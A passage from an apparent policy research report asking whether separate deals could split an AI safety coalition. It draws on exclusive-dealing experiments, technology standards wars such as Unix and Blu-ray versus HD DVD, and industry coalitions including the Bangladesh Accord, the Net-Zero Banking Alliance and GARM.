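Students also accepted offers when they would have earned more by refusing together. When the Copenhagen seller had to offer both buyers the same amount, it couldn't afford to compensate both, so the buyers could have earned 500 points each if both had refused. The offers averaged 194 points, and buyers accepted 35% of them. Since one signature was enough, exclusion succeeded in 53% of rounds. A coalition that needs every member can therefore fail because a nervous minority accepts.

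Those buyers weren't obviously being foolish. When offered 194, a buyer does better on average by refusing only if the other buyer is at least 58% likely to refuse too (194 divided by 335). Buyers refused 65% of the time, so refusing was slightly better on average, but a buyer who was a little less confident that the other would refuse had good reason to sign.

Sellers who could make unequal offers at the same time did best by exploiting this doubt. In 27% of cases they made the textbook divide-and-conquer offer, which was more than 335 points to one buyer and usually very little to the other. In theory this offer always works, but it succeeded only about 72% of the time and left sellers with an average of 119 points. Sellers who made any other pair of offers averaged 183, and those who offered each buyer a moderate sum, between 36 and 235, averaged 208. Only about a third of all exclusions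 in this version came from offers that fully compensated one buyer. Someone who looks only for one very generous separate deal might therefore miss a split in an AI coalition, because several moderate offers to members who doubt each other can also cause one, for less money.

### What happens when buyers can talk

Landeo and Spier (2009), the published version of the 2008 naked exclusion study, bears most directly on coalitions because it let buyers communicate. One seller faced two buyers and chose from four possible payments. In some sessions, the buyers could tell each other their intentions before deciding, but they didn't have to follow through. Standard theory predicts that such talk has no effect.

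When the seller had to treat both buyers alike, talk reduced exclusion and led sellers to make more generous offers. Boone and colleagues describe buyers in this condition as reasonably successful at refusing together. *An experimental study of exclusive contracts* (Smith, 2011) reports a separate experiment, also with equal offers, in which non-binding communication made exclusion less likely. Landeo's review gives no figures for the size of the effect.

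Talk between buyers did less to prevent exclusion when the seller could make unequal offers. Landeo and Spier found that sellers facing buyers who could talk made more divide-and-conquer offers, and that exclusion was more likely than under equal offers. When buyers couldn't talk, letting the seller discriminate made no difference, presumably because buyers who can't coordinate are easy to exclude anyway. Talking can reassure a buyer who is worried about what the other will do, but it doesn't counter a payment that makes signing worthwhile whatever the other does. Communication and equal treatment therefore seem to protect a group better together than separately.

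None of the four experiments let buyers talk to each other while a seller approached them one at a time. This is a serious gap because approaching buyers in turn was the seller's most effective method in Copenhagen, and members of a real coalition can usually talk to each other after the first offer arrives.

Landeo and Spier also tested whether it matters who makes the offer. In some sessions, a computer repeated offers that human sellers had made in earlier sessions, and buyers knew this. Buyers were more likely to accept when a human seller made the offer. Landeo suggests that a human seller can prompt feelings of fairness and reciprocity, which a faceless rival can't. A supplier with a friendly, long-standing relationship with a developer might benefit in the same way, while a coalition may seem impersonal to its members.

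Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, added a fourth participant as the would-be rival, who earned money only if both buyers refused the seller's offer. In some sessions, the rival could send the buyers free-form messages after they saw the offer. These messages reduced exclusion and led to more generous offers. In a safety coalition, the equivalent might be its staff, or an outside body that depends on its work, making the case for staying before a member decides.

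### More members, or a lower quorum?

Smith varied the number of buyers and the share of them that the seller had to sign up. Exclusion was less likely when the seller needed a larger share, which fits the theory's prediction that a coalition with a low quorum is harder to split. The number of buyers had no significant effect, so recruiting more members may not help a coalition much if losing the same fraction of them would still destroy it.

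In the Copenhagen game, one signature is enough for exclusion, so its exclusion rates probably overstate how easily an outsider could break up the Frontier Model Forum, which has no obvious quorum.

### Two sellers competing for one buyer

Kitamura and colleagues studied a different case, in which two manufacturers compete for an exclusive contract with one retailer. In their basic version, if the retailer signs with neither, each manufacturer earns 750 and the retailer earns 600. If it signs with one, that manufacturer earns 1,000 minus what it pays the retailer, and the other earns nothing. The retailer gets 200 plus the payment, so it needs a payment of at least 400 to sign.

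Both manufacturers would prefer that neither make a serious offer. But if each expects the other to make one, they bid the payment up to about 1,000 and are left with almost nothing. Both outcomes are stable in theory, as in the buyers' game.

Exclusive contracts were more common when the manufacturers had more bargaining power. In the version where the retailer has no bargaining power, each manufacturer earns 900 if nobody signs, so a bidding war costs it more. But the retailer also needs only 300 to sign, and this lower price seems to have mattered more to the players. Two cloud or chip suppliers might similarly sign AI developers to exclusive contracts because each fears that the other will do so first. The developers' safety coalition could lose members as a result, even if neither supplier wanted to damage it.

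### How far students resemble firms

The stakes were tiny, which made unfair offers easy to reject. The students in Copenhagen earned about €19 on average for 90 minutes. The 335 points that a buyer lost through exclusion were worth 6.70 Danish kroner, or about 90 euro cents, and turning down an offer of 35 points cost less than 10 cents. A developer with investors to answer to might find it much harder to refuse a small payment that left it better off, so the payments needed to split a real coalition could be closer to the theory's low figures. Landeo notes that the evidence on larger stakes is mixed, and that students behave much like other people in abstract experiments of this kind.

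The buyers in Copenhagen were also anonymous. They played repeatedly but didn't know whom they had met before, so they couldn't build a reputation for holding firm or punish a buyer who had signed. Executives of AI companies know each other and expect to deal with each other for years, which should make joint refusal easier. But their lawyers may advise them not to discuss a supplier's offer with competitors at all. The buyers in the experiments, as in the basic theory, also didn't compete with each other.

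These differences push in opposite directions, so we can probably learn little about companies from the exact exclusion rates. The comparisons between conditions are more useful, because the stakes were small and the players anonymous in both conditions being compared. Even those comparisons may not carry over if firms reason further ahead than students do. Simultaneous offers would then work better too, so the seller might gain less from approaching members in turn.

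Boone and colleagues advise antitrust authorities to be suspicious of a company that staggers its exclusive contracts over time. They argue that a company has no reason to stagger contracts that serve a legitimate purpose, such as protecting an investment. Staggered contracts with AI developers would be weaker grounds for suspicion, since a cloud or chip supplier may sign developers in different months only because their old contracts expire at different times or because new data centres open one by one.

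## Do separate partnerships split standards groups in technology industries?

Firms in computing and electronics, which have much more at stake than students in a laboratory, regularly form coalitions to agree on a standard format, then disagree over whose format it should be. Separate deals have divided some of these coalitions, but the firm behind the deal was seldom dominant, and most of the camps eventually reunited.

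### Which camp does a firm join?

The political scientist Robert Axelrod and four colleagues modelled how firms choose between alliances in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (1995). They assumed that a firm wants to join a large camp, because a standard with many backers is more likely to win, but wants its rivals, especially its closest ones, to stay outside that camp.

The calculation uses each firm's size and whether each pair of firms are close or distant rivals. A firm's payoff from a camp is the combined size of the other members, minus *α* times the combined size of its distant rivals in the camp and (*α* + *β*) times that of its close rivals. A set of camps is stable if no firm can raise its payoff by switching camps on its own. The stable sets are the model's predictions.

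Axelrod and colleagues tested the model on Unix, an operating system that AT&T owned and licensed to other computer makers. Each maker had altered it, and the database company Informix wrote software for more than 100 versions. In 1987 AT&T began building a unified Unix with Sun Microsystems, which made workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers), and in early 1988 it agreed to buy up to a fifth of Sun. Other licensees feared that Sun would get an unfair advantage, and several of them, including IBM, DEC and Hewlett-Packard, set up the Open Software Foundation that year. AT&T, Sun and their allies responded by forming Unix International.

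The test covered nine firms. AT&T, DEC, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Prime made many kinds of computer, while Apollo, Intergraph, Silicon Graphics and Sun specialised in workstations. The test treated firms of the same type as close rivals.

When *α* and *β* are both 1, a distant rival adds nothing to a camp's appeal because the penalty cancels out its size, and a close rival subtracts its whole size. Each firm therefore joins the camp where its close rivals have the smaller combined size. Sun ends up opposite the other three workstation makers, and DEC and Hewlett-Packard end up opposite AT&T, IBM and Prime. Sun can be in the same camp as either DEC and Hewlett-Packard or AT&T, IBM and Prime, so only two of the 256 possible ways of sorting nine firms into two camps are stable.

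One of the model's two predictions wrongly put Sun with DEC and Hewlett-Packard. The other put Sun with AT&T, IBM and Prime, and was wrong only about IBM. Two random guesses would do that well about 8% of the time. This is decent support for the model, but it comes from a single case whose outcome the researchers already knew.

The model is probably wrong about IBM because it includes firms' size and rivalry but not who owned Unix. IBM, DEC and Hewlett-Packard were close rivals, but they joined forces because they all depended on a licence from AT&T, which had just teamed up with one of their competitors.

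AT&T controlled Unix, which made it the closest thing to a dominant firm in this case, and its deal with Sun divided the industry. The split seems to have been accidental, since AT&T wanted everyone to use one Unix, preferably its own. The deal frightened the other licensees into forming a rival coalition, whereas a divide-and-conquer offer would have made them cheaper to win over.

The two camps competed until March 1993, when their main members began working together, partly because Microsoft was moving into their markets. The two organisations merged a year later. *Conceiving Open Systems* (2009), a history of the period, calls the attempt to create a standard Unix "the story of a failure".

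### Paying film studios to change sides

Companies used money much more openly in the contest between two high-definition successors to the DVD, which grew out of an argument about royalties. Two camps of electronics companies had merged their designs to create the original DVD, and manufacturers then paid $10 to $20 in royalties for every player, games console and computer that used it. Most of this went to Toshiba and Panasonic, which held the most patents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A slow-motion fight scene in high definition*. The newspaper estimated that licensing fees on the next format could be worth $10 billion or more.

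In February 2002, nine electronics companies led by Sony announced the Blu-ray disc independently of the DVD Forum, the industry group that oversaw the DVD and was chaired by Toshiba. Blu-ray's supporters also had votes in the Forum and twice blocked Toshiba's preferred format. Toshiba's side then added three members and changed the voting rules, and in 2003 the Forum adopted Toshiba's format as HD DVD. Talks on combining the two formats failed in August 2005.

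In this case, a separate partnership did split an existing coalition, but neither Sony nor Toshiba was dominant. Each led a large camp, and the firms that broke away did so for a bigger share of the royalties, not because anyone had paid them to.

The payments came later, when both camps needed films. Toshiba's market research had found that more people would buy its players if HD DVD matched Blu-ray's choice of titles. In August 2007, Toshiba paid Paramount and DreamWorks Animation a total of $150 million for exclusive support, according to people who knew the terms and spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Paramount had been releasing films in both formats. Gizmodo's *HD DVD Paid $150 million to Studios for "Promotional Consideration"* relays a report that $50 million went to Paramount and $100 million to DreamWorks. The payment combined cash and guaranteed promotion, according to TV Technology's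 *Two movie studios support HD-DVD format*, so the studios may have valued it at less than $150 million.

Warner Bros. was then the only major studio still supporting both formats. It also had the largest share of high-definition disc sales, which made it pivotal, and both sides courted it. On 4 January 2008 it chose Blu-ray. The Los Angeles Times reported in *DVD format war appears to be over* that, with Warner, the studios backing Blu-ray had about 70% of the home video market.

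Nobody has established whether Sony paid Warner and 20th Century Fox to back Blu-ray. TechRadar (2008) relayed an unconfirmed Gizmodo story that Warner got between $400 million and $500 million and Fox got $120 million. According to the story, Fox had been about to switch to HD DVD, and Warner planned to follow whichever format Fox chose. Warner's chairman, Barry Meyer, denied to the Los Angeles Times that anyone had offered the studio a large cheque.

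Warner had good reasons to choose Blu-ray even without a payment. Blu-ray films were outselling HD DVD films by two to one. Kevin Tsujihara, its head of home entertainment, said the format war was also hurting sales of ordinary DVDs, because people who had bought high-definition televisions were putting off buying any films. He estimated that the industry's sales had fallen by a little over 2% in the year (Fortt, 2008, *Warner*). A Forrester Research survey found that 28% of people didn't intend to buy a high-definition player because of the format war. Warner had proposed a disc that would carry both formats, but no other studio wanted it.

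A payment may therefore have sped up a choice Warner was going to make anyway, or made it more attractive. If the figures are right, they fit the theory in one respect, because Warner, the pivotal studio, got about three times as much as Paramount and DreamWorks together.

Netflix, Best Buy and Walmart all moved towards Blu-ray in mid-February, and Toshiba gave up on HD DVD on the 19th, 46 days after Warner's announcement. Universal switched the same day and Paramount the next, by which time neither had any bargaining power left. Toshiba's $150 million had secured Paramount's support for six months.

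Researchers who studied the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD mostly agree that companies decided it, not the public. *Why Blu-ray vs. HD-DVD Is Not VHS vs. Betamax* (Christ and Slowak, 2009) found that consumers wait for a dominant standard when they can't tell which technology is better, so suppliers have to break the deadlock. *Pushing technological progress by strategic manoeuvring* (den Uijl and de Vries, 2013) credits Blu-ray's win to its recruitment of companies along the whole supply chain and its use of games consoles. Sony had put a Blu-ray drive in every PlayStation 3, at a heavy loss, and had sold about 10 million of the consoles by the time Toshiba gave up on HD DVD. This probably did more to persuade the studios than any single payment, although the effects of the two are hard to separate.

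### Keeping a rival out of the founding group

A powerful firm can also weaken a rival by shaping a coalition before it forms. In the early 2000s, software companies wanted to use web services to let programs on different computer systems exchange data over the internet. On 6 February 2002, nine companies launched the Web Services Interoperability Organization (WS-I) to ensure that their versions worked together. The founders were Accenture, BEA Systems, Fujitsu, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP (Microsoft, 2002). Sun was not among them, although its programming language, Java, was one of the two main platforms for web services.

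The reason came out in court three months later. Several US states were seeking tougher antitrust penalties against Microsoft, and their lawyers produced an e-mail in which Bill Gates discussed a project code-named "foo". He wrote, "I can live with this if we have the positioning clearly in our favor," and added that he particularly didn't want Sun among the founders. Information Age's *Microsoft blocked out Sun in web services group* (2002) identifies "foo" as Microsoft's internal name for WS-I. *Wary Sun Weighs Joining Web Services Group*, in the trade magazine CRN, cites an anonymous source who said Microsoft and IBM had both voted against giving Sun a board seat.

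Sun refused to join except as an equal. This hurt WS-I too, because a standard for connecting everyone's software is worth less if a major supplier stays outside. Morrissey (2002) reported in *Can Sun Play Well With Others?* that WS-I's board set up a working group in June 2002 to plan an increase from nine seats to 11. WS-I's vice-chairman said that 11 members had expressed interest in seats and that the plan had nothing to do with Sun. Ted Schadler, an analyst at Forrester, advised Sun to accept the offer.

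Sun joined WS-I in October 2002, after the members had approved the larger board, and won a seat the following March. *Sun Wins WS-I Seat* (Taft, 2003) reported that Sun got the most votes and so received a two-year term, while the other new director, from webMethods, got one year. WS-I had more than 170 members by then (WS-I, 2003). Sun's representative said he would have preferred a more permanent seat.

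Embarrassment over the e-mails may have helped Sun, but it can't be the whole explanation, because CRN's *Source* reported that IBM proposed enlarging the board just before the evidence became public. IBM sold a lot of Java software itself, so it had its own reasons to want Sun involved.

Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the group's success. eWeek reported that at a later hearing in Sun's lawsuit, a Microsoft witness, Layman, testified that Microsoft would sell more software if its software worked well with many kinds of computer. Sun's lawyer then confronted him with e-mails about "foo". Microsoft could have had both motives, since a firm may want a common standard and still want its main competitor to have little say in it.

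WS-I was never split, but Microsoft and IBM used a separate partnership to decide who would have influence at the start, and Sun lost about a year of influence. A similar delay would matter more in a coalition that settled its main rules in the first few months.

### Apple's choice of wireless charger

Wireless charging had three rival coalitions by 2012. The Wireless Power Consortium, founded in 2008, promoted the Qi standard. In 2012 the charger company Powermat and its partner Procter & Gamble started the Power Matters Alliance, which recruited AT&T, Google and Starbucks. Samsung and Qualcomm helped found the Alliance for Wireless Power the same year. The two newer groups merged in 2015 to form the AirFuel Alliance, but cafés and phone makers still had to choose between incompatible chargers. Samsung avoided the choice by selling phones that worked with both Qi and Powermat's system.

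Apple joined the Wireless Power Consortium in February 2017 and announced its first iPhones with Qi charging that September. Powermat then said it would update its chargers in Starbucks to work with the new iPhones, and in January 2018 it joined the consortium too.

Apple was dominant in the relevant sense because any maker of public chargers would want iPhone owners as customers. Its decision to adopt Qi affected Qi's rivals much as Warner's decision had affected HD DVD, except that Apple didn't need to pay anyone, since charger companies could see which standard iPhones would use. Qi was already ahead, so Apple probably did more to shorten the contest than to determine its outcome.

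Apple gained influence over the Qi wireless charging standard in return for joining the Wireless Power Consortium. In 2023 the consortium announced Qi2, a new version of the standard that builds on Apple's magnetic charging design. Members of a coalition may welcome a large firm because its arrival ends a division, and later find that the rules have moved toward that firm's approach.

### Dissatisfied members, and one large firm that walked out

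Some members leave a coalition's process because they dislike its plans, even though nobody has offered them anything. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets many of the technical rules for web pages. By 2004 it was concentrating on XHTML 2, a new page language that was not compatible with the existing web. At a W3C workshop that June, the browser makers Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML, the language websites already used. The participants rejected the idea by 14 votes to 8.

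Within days, people from Mozilla, Opera and Apple announced their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). The companies kept their W3C memberships but developed HTML in the new group. Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer had about nine in ten users at the time, was not among the founders, so this was a rival coalition of small browser makers. In 2007 the W3C adopted WHATWG's draft as the starting point for what became HTML5, and it later abandoned XHTML 2. The two groups later published competing versions of HTML for several years. In 2019 they agreed to maintain only one, with WHATWG in charge of writing it.

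The rival group replaced a stalled process, and web users are probably better off for it. If the W3C could have stopped its members from working elsewhere, browser makers might have spent years on a language that few websites wanted.

An earlier departure from the W3C looks more like the kind of split this report is about. In 2003 Microsoft left a W3C group that was writing rules for how web services should work together in sequence. Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at the research firm Redmonk, thought Microsoft disagreed with the group's approach and preferred an alternative it had already invested in, according to *Microsoft's Exit from W3C Group Stirs Dissent*. Microsoft had written that alternative with IBM and BEA, and they took it to a different standards body, where it became an official standard in 2007. The W3C group closed in 2009 without finishing its own standard.

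In this case, a dominant firm had a separate partnership and left the common effort, and its own version prevailed. It is less clear that the partnership caused the W3C's version to fail. Many standards fail on their own, and IBM's support alone might have been enough for the firm's version to prevail.

### What the statistics on consortia add

Firms sometimes belong to several standards groups at once and stay in all of them. These cases are less memorable than format wars, which firms fought in public, but some disc makers joined both camps even during a format war. M'Chirgui, Chanel and Calcei (2010) examined why in *Why are some coalitions more successful than others in setting standards?*

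Aija Leiponen's *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008) studies 3GPP, the formal body where phone makers and network suppliers write the standards for mobile networks. Its members propose changes to draft specifications, and committees accept or reject them. Leiponen found that firms had more influence on the specifications if they also met other members in outside technical consortia. They could use those meetings to settle differences and gather support before the committee voted.

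This suggests that outside partnerships often strengthen a firm's position in the main body and so give it a reason to stay. They can still shift power within the body, because a firm outside the partnership may arrive at the committee after its competitors have agreed on an answer. A dominant firm that can get its way through partnerships, or by hiring consultants who have votes, has less need to split the group. Firms that are already influential may also receive more invitations to partnerships, which could explain part of the link between partnerships and influence.

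In *Standards, Consortia, and Innovation* (2014), Justus Baron, Yann Ménière and Tim Pohlmann asked whether such consortia change how much their members invest in a standard. They distinguished two problems: firms may do too little research because they free ride on each other's, or too much because they are racing for royalties. Judging by patents, joining a consortium increased research more where free riding was the main problem. A smaller group alongside a large one may therefore get useful work done that the large one can't, which is some reason not to treat every side arrangement as a threat.

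None of this shows how often separate deals break up coalitions. Baron and Daniel Spulber published a large database of standards organisations and their members in 2018, and researchers could use it to count departures. But a membership list doesn't show why a firm left or what another firm had offered it.

### Why camps with incompatible products tend to reunite

These six cases are too few and too famous to show how often separate partnerships split standards groups. Quiet splits, in which a firm just stops attending, would rarely make the news. A separate partnership divided an existing coalition in two of the six cases, the DVD Forum and the W3C's web services group, and only Microsoft, in the web services case, was plausibly dominant. In the HTML case, the new group replaced a stalled one. AT&T's deal with Sun provoked a rival coalition, but there had been no single coalition to split.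 WS-I's founders kept a competitor out for a while, and the wireless charging groups started separately.

The division ended in all five cases that had two competing camps or versions. The split between the two Unix camps lasted about five years, and the one between the two HTML groups lasted 15. Some of the divisions ended in compromise, but HD DVD and the W3C's web services rules lost to their rivals.

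van Wegberg (2003), in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions*, describes a debate over whether having so many separate standards bodies prevents coordination. For compatibility standards, there is at least a strong force in the other direction. If the six firms in the earlier plug example divide into two camps of three with different plugs, each firm gets −1 instead of 8. Every firm therefore gains 9 from ending the division, whichever plug they choose.

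Royalties can delay this, as they did with the discs, because the owner of the winning standard earns more than the others. But customers complain about incompatible products, and shops get tired of stocking both. Walmart's head of consumer electronics told the Los Angeles Times that he wished somebody would make the decision. The pressure is weaker where the two groups of customers seldom meet, which is one reason different countries still have different mains plugs.

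A safety rule works differently, because firms that abandon it still benefit from the others' compliance. Suppose three of the six firms in the earlier safety example drop out. The three that still comply get −1 each, and the three that left get 9 each. If all three returned together, every firm would get 8. The remaining members would each gain 9, but the returning firms would each lose 1, and a firm that returned alone would lose 7. The firms that left therefore have no reason to return.

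Two coalitions with different but equally protective safety rules would not face much pressure to merge either. If three firms follow one rule and three follow the other, everyone gets 8, the same as under a single rule. Customers can easily see that a disc doesn't fit a player, but they are unlikely to notice that two AI developers use different thresholds for biological risk.

The parts of an AI safety coalition's work that resemble a plug standard, such as shared test methods or a common format for reporting flaws, might therefore recover from a split without help. Thresholds that stop a company from releasing a profitable model probably would not recover unless regulators, insurers or large customers made leaving expensive. To do lasting damage, a dominant firm would have to draw members away from the costly rules, but it would not need to disrupt the shared tests.

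## What became of voluntary safety and conduct coalitions in other industries?

Coalitions whose members paid to protect other people are a better guide to costly AI safety rules than format wars are. The closest example is the garment trade, where Walmart and Gap rejected a binding safety agreement and helped start their own.

### Two safety agreements in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had checked two of the factories inside against a voluntary code shortly before the collapse, according to *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017).

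Unions and campaigners had tried to prevent this kind of disaster a year earlier by asking Western brands to pay for building safety in Bangladesh. Their plan needed at least four companies but only two joined, the American group PVH and the German retailer Tchibo, so it fell short without any action by a dominant firm.

After the collapse, a stronger version of the plan became the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which eventually had more than 200 corporate members. Walmart, Gap and some other American retailers didn't want its legal obligations. In July 2013, two months after the Accord, they launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Donaghey and Reinecke compare the two:

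| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, from 20 countries | 29, all but one North American |
| Factories covered, October 2016 | 1,646 | 770, half of them shared with the Accord |
| Minimum commitment | Five years | Two years |
| Legal force | Unions can take a company to binding arbitration | Only the fees are binding |
| Orders | Companies keep buying from Bangladesh at the same volume for two years | No commitment |
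| Highest fee | $500,000 a year | $1 million a year |
| Governing body | Three brands and three unions, with the UN's labour agency in the chair | Brands and outside experts; unions only advise |

The Accord had legal force, which the Alliance lacked. In 2016, two international union federations took two brands to arbitration in The Hague for failing to deal with hazards that inspectors had found. Both brands settled, and one paid $2 million for repairs and $300,000 to a fund for workers (Ahlquist and Mosley 2021, *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives*).

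Donaghey and Reinecke, who interviewed 69 people in Bangladesh and in the brands' home countries, conclude that the Alliance mostly strengthened the Accord rather than weakening it by giving companies a cheaper way to look responsible. Journalists, unions and student protesters kept comparing the two programmes, so Alliance brands had to match parts of the Accord to seem credible. The Alliance set up a committee of labour representatives and, nine months after its launch, added a rule against punishing workers who refused to enter a dangerous building. The two groups also agreed on common inspection standards and accepted each other's inspections. Competition also put some pressure on the Accord to show that its approach was at least as rigorous.

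The rules did not converge on everything. The Accord protected any worker who believed a building was unsafe, while the Alliance required "an imminent and serious danger" to the worker's life. A factory that retaliated against workers lost all the Accord brands as customers, but each Alliance brand could decide for itself whether to keep buying from it. The Alliance never accepted binding arbitration.

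This pattern resembles the earlier distinction between compatibility and safety standards. A common inspection standard helped everyone because factories that supplied both groups needed one set of building rules. Legal liability only added to a brand's costs, and the brands that had formed the Alliance to avoid it kept avoiding it.

The Alliance did better than the Accord in one respect, which was how quickly it paid workers when a factory closed for safety reasons. It gave them up to two months' wages from its own fund. The Accord promised more but expected workers and employers to negotiate the payments, and some workers waited more than a year. Even some union officials whose organisations had signed the Accord told Donaghey and Reinecke that they preferred the Alliance's speed.

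Neither study reports a company that switched from the Accord to the Alliance. Ahlquist and Mosley used American customs records to identify 1,356 firms that imported clothes from Bangladesh, then checked which had joined either programme. After allowing for import volume, visibility to consumers and stock-market listing, they found that American firms were 85% less likely than foreign ones to sign the Accord, but about as likely to join the Alliance. Many of the Alliance's members would therefore probably have stayed out of the Accord anyway, although without the Alliance campaigners might have pressured a few of them into joining.

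Firms that joined neither group were a bigger problem. Ahlquist and Mosley could trace only 4% of the shipments to Accord members and 13% to Alliance members. These figures are minimums, because some importers hide their names in customs records. The programmes also covered a larger share of factories than of shipments, since factories often work for several brands. Still, most importers seem to have left others to pay for safety. The ones that joined tended to be large importers, well-known brands or listed companies, which had the most to lose from another disaster.

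The two groups' repair figures are similar. By the end of the Accord's first term in 2018, factories had fixed nearly 90% of the problems found in its first inspections. The Alliance reported 93% in its final report, with repairs complete at 428 factories, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). But the Alliance had also removed 178 factories from its list for making too little progress, which probably raised its average. Although it had less control over its own members, the Alliance was quicker to punish suppliers. By September 2016, it had suspended 97 factories, about 13% of the number it then covered, while the Accord had cut off 41, or about 2.5%.

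The Accord's most serious opponents were local. It had excluded Bangladeshi factory owners from its governing body, and some of them complained that brands never paid enough for the repairs. In 2018 the country's High Court ordered the Accord to stop work there. The Accord got a reprieve, but in June 2020 a new body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, took over its Bangladesh office. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reports that the council, unlike the Accord, can't legally force brands to stop buying from factories that fall behind on repairs. The Alliance had closed at the end of 2018.

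According to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), the council covered 1,773 factories by June 2026 and had verified repairs to 81% of the 156,325 problems it had recorded. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress has slipped since 2018, because the total now includes problems that inspectors found on later visits, and the council changed its method of calculation in 2026. Around 200 brands have signed the Accord's international successor, so the coalition outlived its rival.

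### Rival labels for timber

Forest certification produced a similar rivalry over a longer period. In 1993 environmental groups, timber buyers and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which lets forest owners use its label if they follow its rules. Timber and landowner associations in North America and Europe responded with their own labels, many of which now belong to the umbrella body PEFC.

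Christine Overdevest, a sociologist who compared the schemes in 2010, argued that their rules had gradually become stricter. Campaigners published side-by-side comparisons, large buyers paid attention, and the industry schemes closed some of the gaps. The American scheme, for example, at first let companies report on themselves and later brought in outside auditors.

The schemes have not become equivalent, however. Many environmental groups still consider the FSC stricter. PEFC's schemes have improved, and they have attracted more members and cover more forest than the FSC. Overdevest's argument is hard to test, because the industry might eventually have adopted outside audits without competition.

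Campaigners can also drive firms towards the weaker scheme. Ahlquist and Mosley cite research on forestry companies by Sasser and colleagues, which suggests that activists who target a firm may push it away from the programme they favour. American firms were more likely than European ones to see these groups as adversaries. Pressure to raise standards therefore seems to require an outsider who can compare the rules and whose opinion matters to customers.

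### Why did the banks leave their climate alliance?

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 with UN support, lost its members quickly. They had promised to bring the emissions linked to their lending down to net zero by 2050, and the group had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The six largest American banks left within about nine weeks of Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024. Goldman Sachs left first, on 6 December, followed by Wells Fargo on 20 December, Citigroup and Bank of America on 31 December, Morgan Stanley on 2 January 2025 and JPMorgan Chase on 7 January.

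This looks like the chain of departures in the four-member example, where each exit reduces what the next firm loses by leaving, and JPMorgan, the largest bank, even left last. But pressure on all the banks at once would produce much the same sequence. In the earlier six-firm safety rule with a club benefit, each member gained only 1 by staying. An outside penalty of 2 on membership would make every firm leave, whatever the others did, and the order of exits would depend only on which boards met first.

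The American banks did face a common pressure. Insurance Journal (2025) reported allegations by some US lawmakers that membership of the alliance broke antitrust rules. Since 2021, Texas had barred its public bodies from most contracts with companies it judged to be boycotting oil and gas producers, and its attorney general had begun investigating banks over their membership.

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left a separate climate group, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, in January 2025, and that group then suspended its activities, according to ESG Dive (2025). BlackRock hadn't belonged to the bankers' group, so it lost no club benefit when Goldman Sachs and the others left, but it faced pressure from many of the same politicians. Its exit therefore suggests that political pressure explains more of what happened in America that winter than the chain of departures does.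 The banks' example may still have made BlackRock's decision less conspicuous.

Later departures look more like a chain reaction. Canada's largest banks left in January, and in July HSBC became the first large British bank to leave. Barclays followed on 1 August, saying that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. Barclays also has a large American business, so it may have had other reasons that it preferred not to give, but its stated reason matches the theory, in which membership loses its benefit as others leave.

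The alliance tried to keep its members by relaxing its guidance in April 2025, so that banks no longer had to align their lending with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. HSBC and Barclays left anyway. The change helped little because the politicians objected to the banks' membership of the group, however loose its targets were.

In late August the alliance paused its activities and asked members to vote on replacing it with published guidance that any bank could use. The members agreed, and the alliance ceased operations on 3 October 2025. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reported that the guidance on setting climate targets would stay available. Banks can therefore still use the guidance, but none has to follow it.

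The nearest thing to a dominant party was a group of American officials who could investigate banks or deny them business. No dominant firm was trying to split the alliance, and nobody is known to have paid a bank to leave. An AI coalition could lose members in the same way if a government disliked it, and outsiders might wrongly blame a rival company.

### The advertisers' group that X sued

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) closed within days of a lawsuit by one company, X (formerly Twitter). The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, had started GARM in 2019 to agree on definitions of harmful content, so that brands could avoid advertising next to it. Many advertisers cut their spending on X after Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022.

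X sued the federation and several of its members in August 2024, alleging that they had used GARM to organise an illegal boycott that cost X billions of dollars in revenue. The federation denied wrongdoing but wound GARM down almost immediately, saying that the allegations had drained its resources. X added more companies to the suit in February 2025, including Nestlé, Lego and Shell.

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the lawsuit on 26 March 2026 because X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers. In her view, lower revenue or having to cut prices for advertisers was not enough (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform*, 2026). By then GARM had been closed for 19 months.

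When X and the federation settled in July 2026, the federation agreed not to revive GARM or establish anything similar, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). The federation made this concession even though it had won in court. It may have wanted to avoid an appeal or had no plans to revive GARM anyway.

X sold much less advertising than Google or Meta, so it wasn't dominant in its market, but it could afford a long lawsuit more easily than GARM could. It also didn't need to win over GARM's members one at a time. X reached a separate agreement with the advertiser Unilever and dropped the company from its lawsuit in October 2024, but GARM had already closed.

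Other coalitions with small budgets have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue of $3 million would not pay for many months of a large antitrust case, although its members could easily cover the cost if they thought the Forum was worth defending. GARM's members included some of the world's richest consumer-goods companies, and the federation still chose to close it. Each member probably thought GARM was not worth the trouble of appearing in the lawsuit.

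### Responsible Care, a coalition that stayed together and did little

For years, the American chemical industry's safety programme doesn't seem to have made its members cleaner, even though no large firm attacked it and no rival group drew its members away.

The chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion had turned against chemical companies after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% a decade earlier. Most people didn't distinguish between one chemical company and another, so a careless firm harmed the reputation of careful ones.

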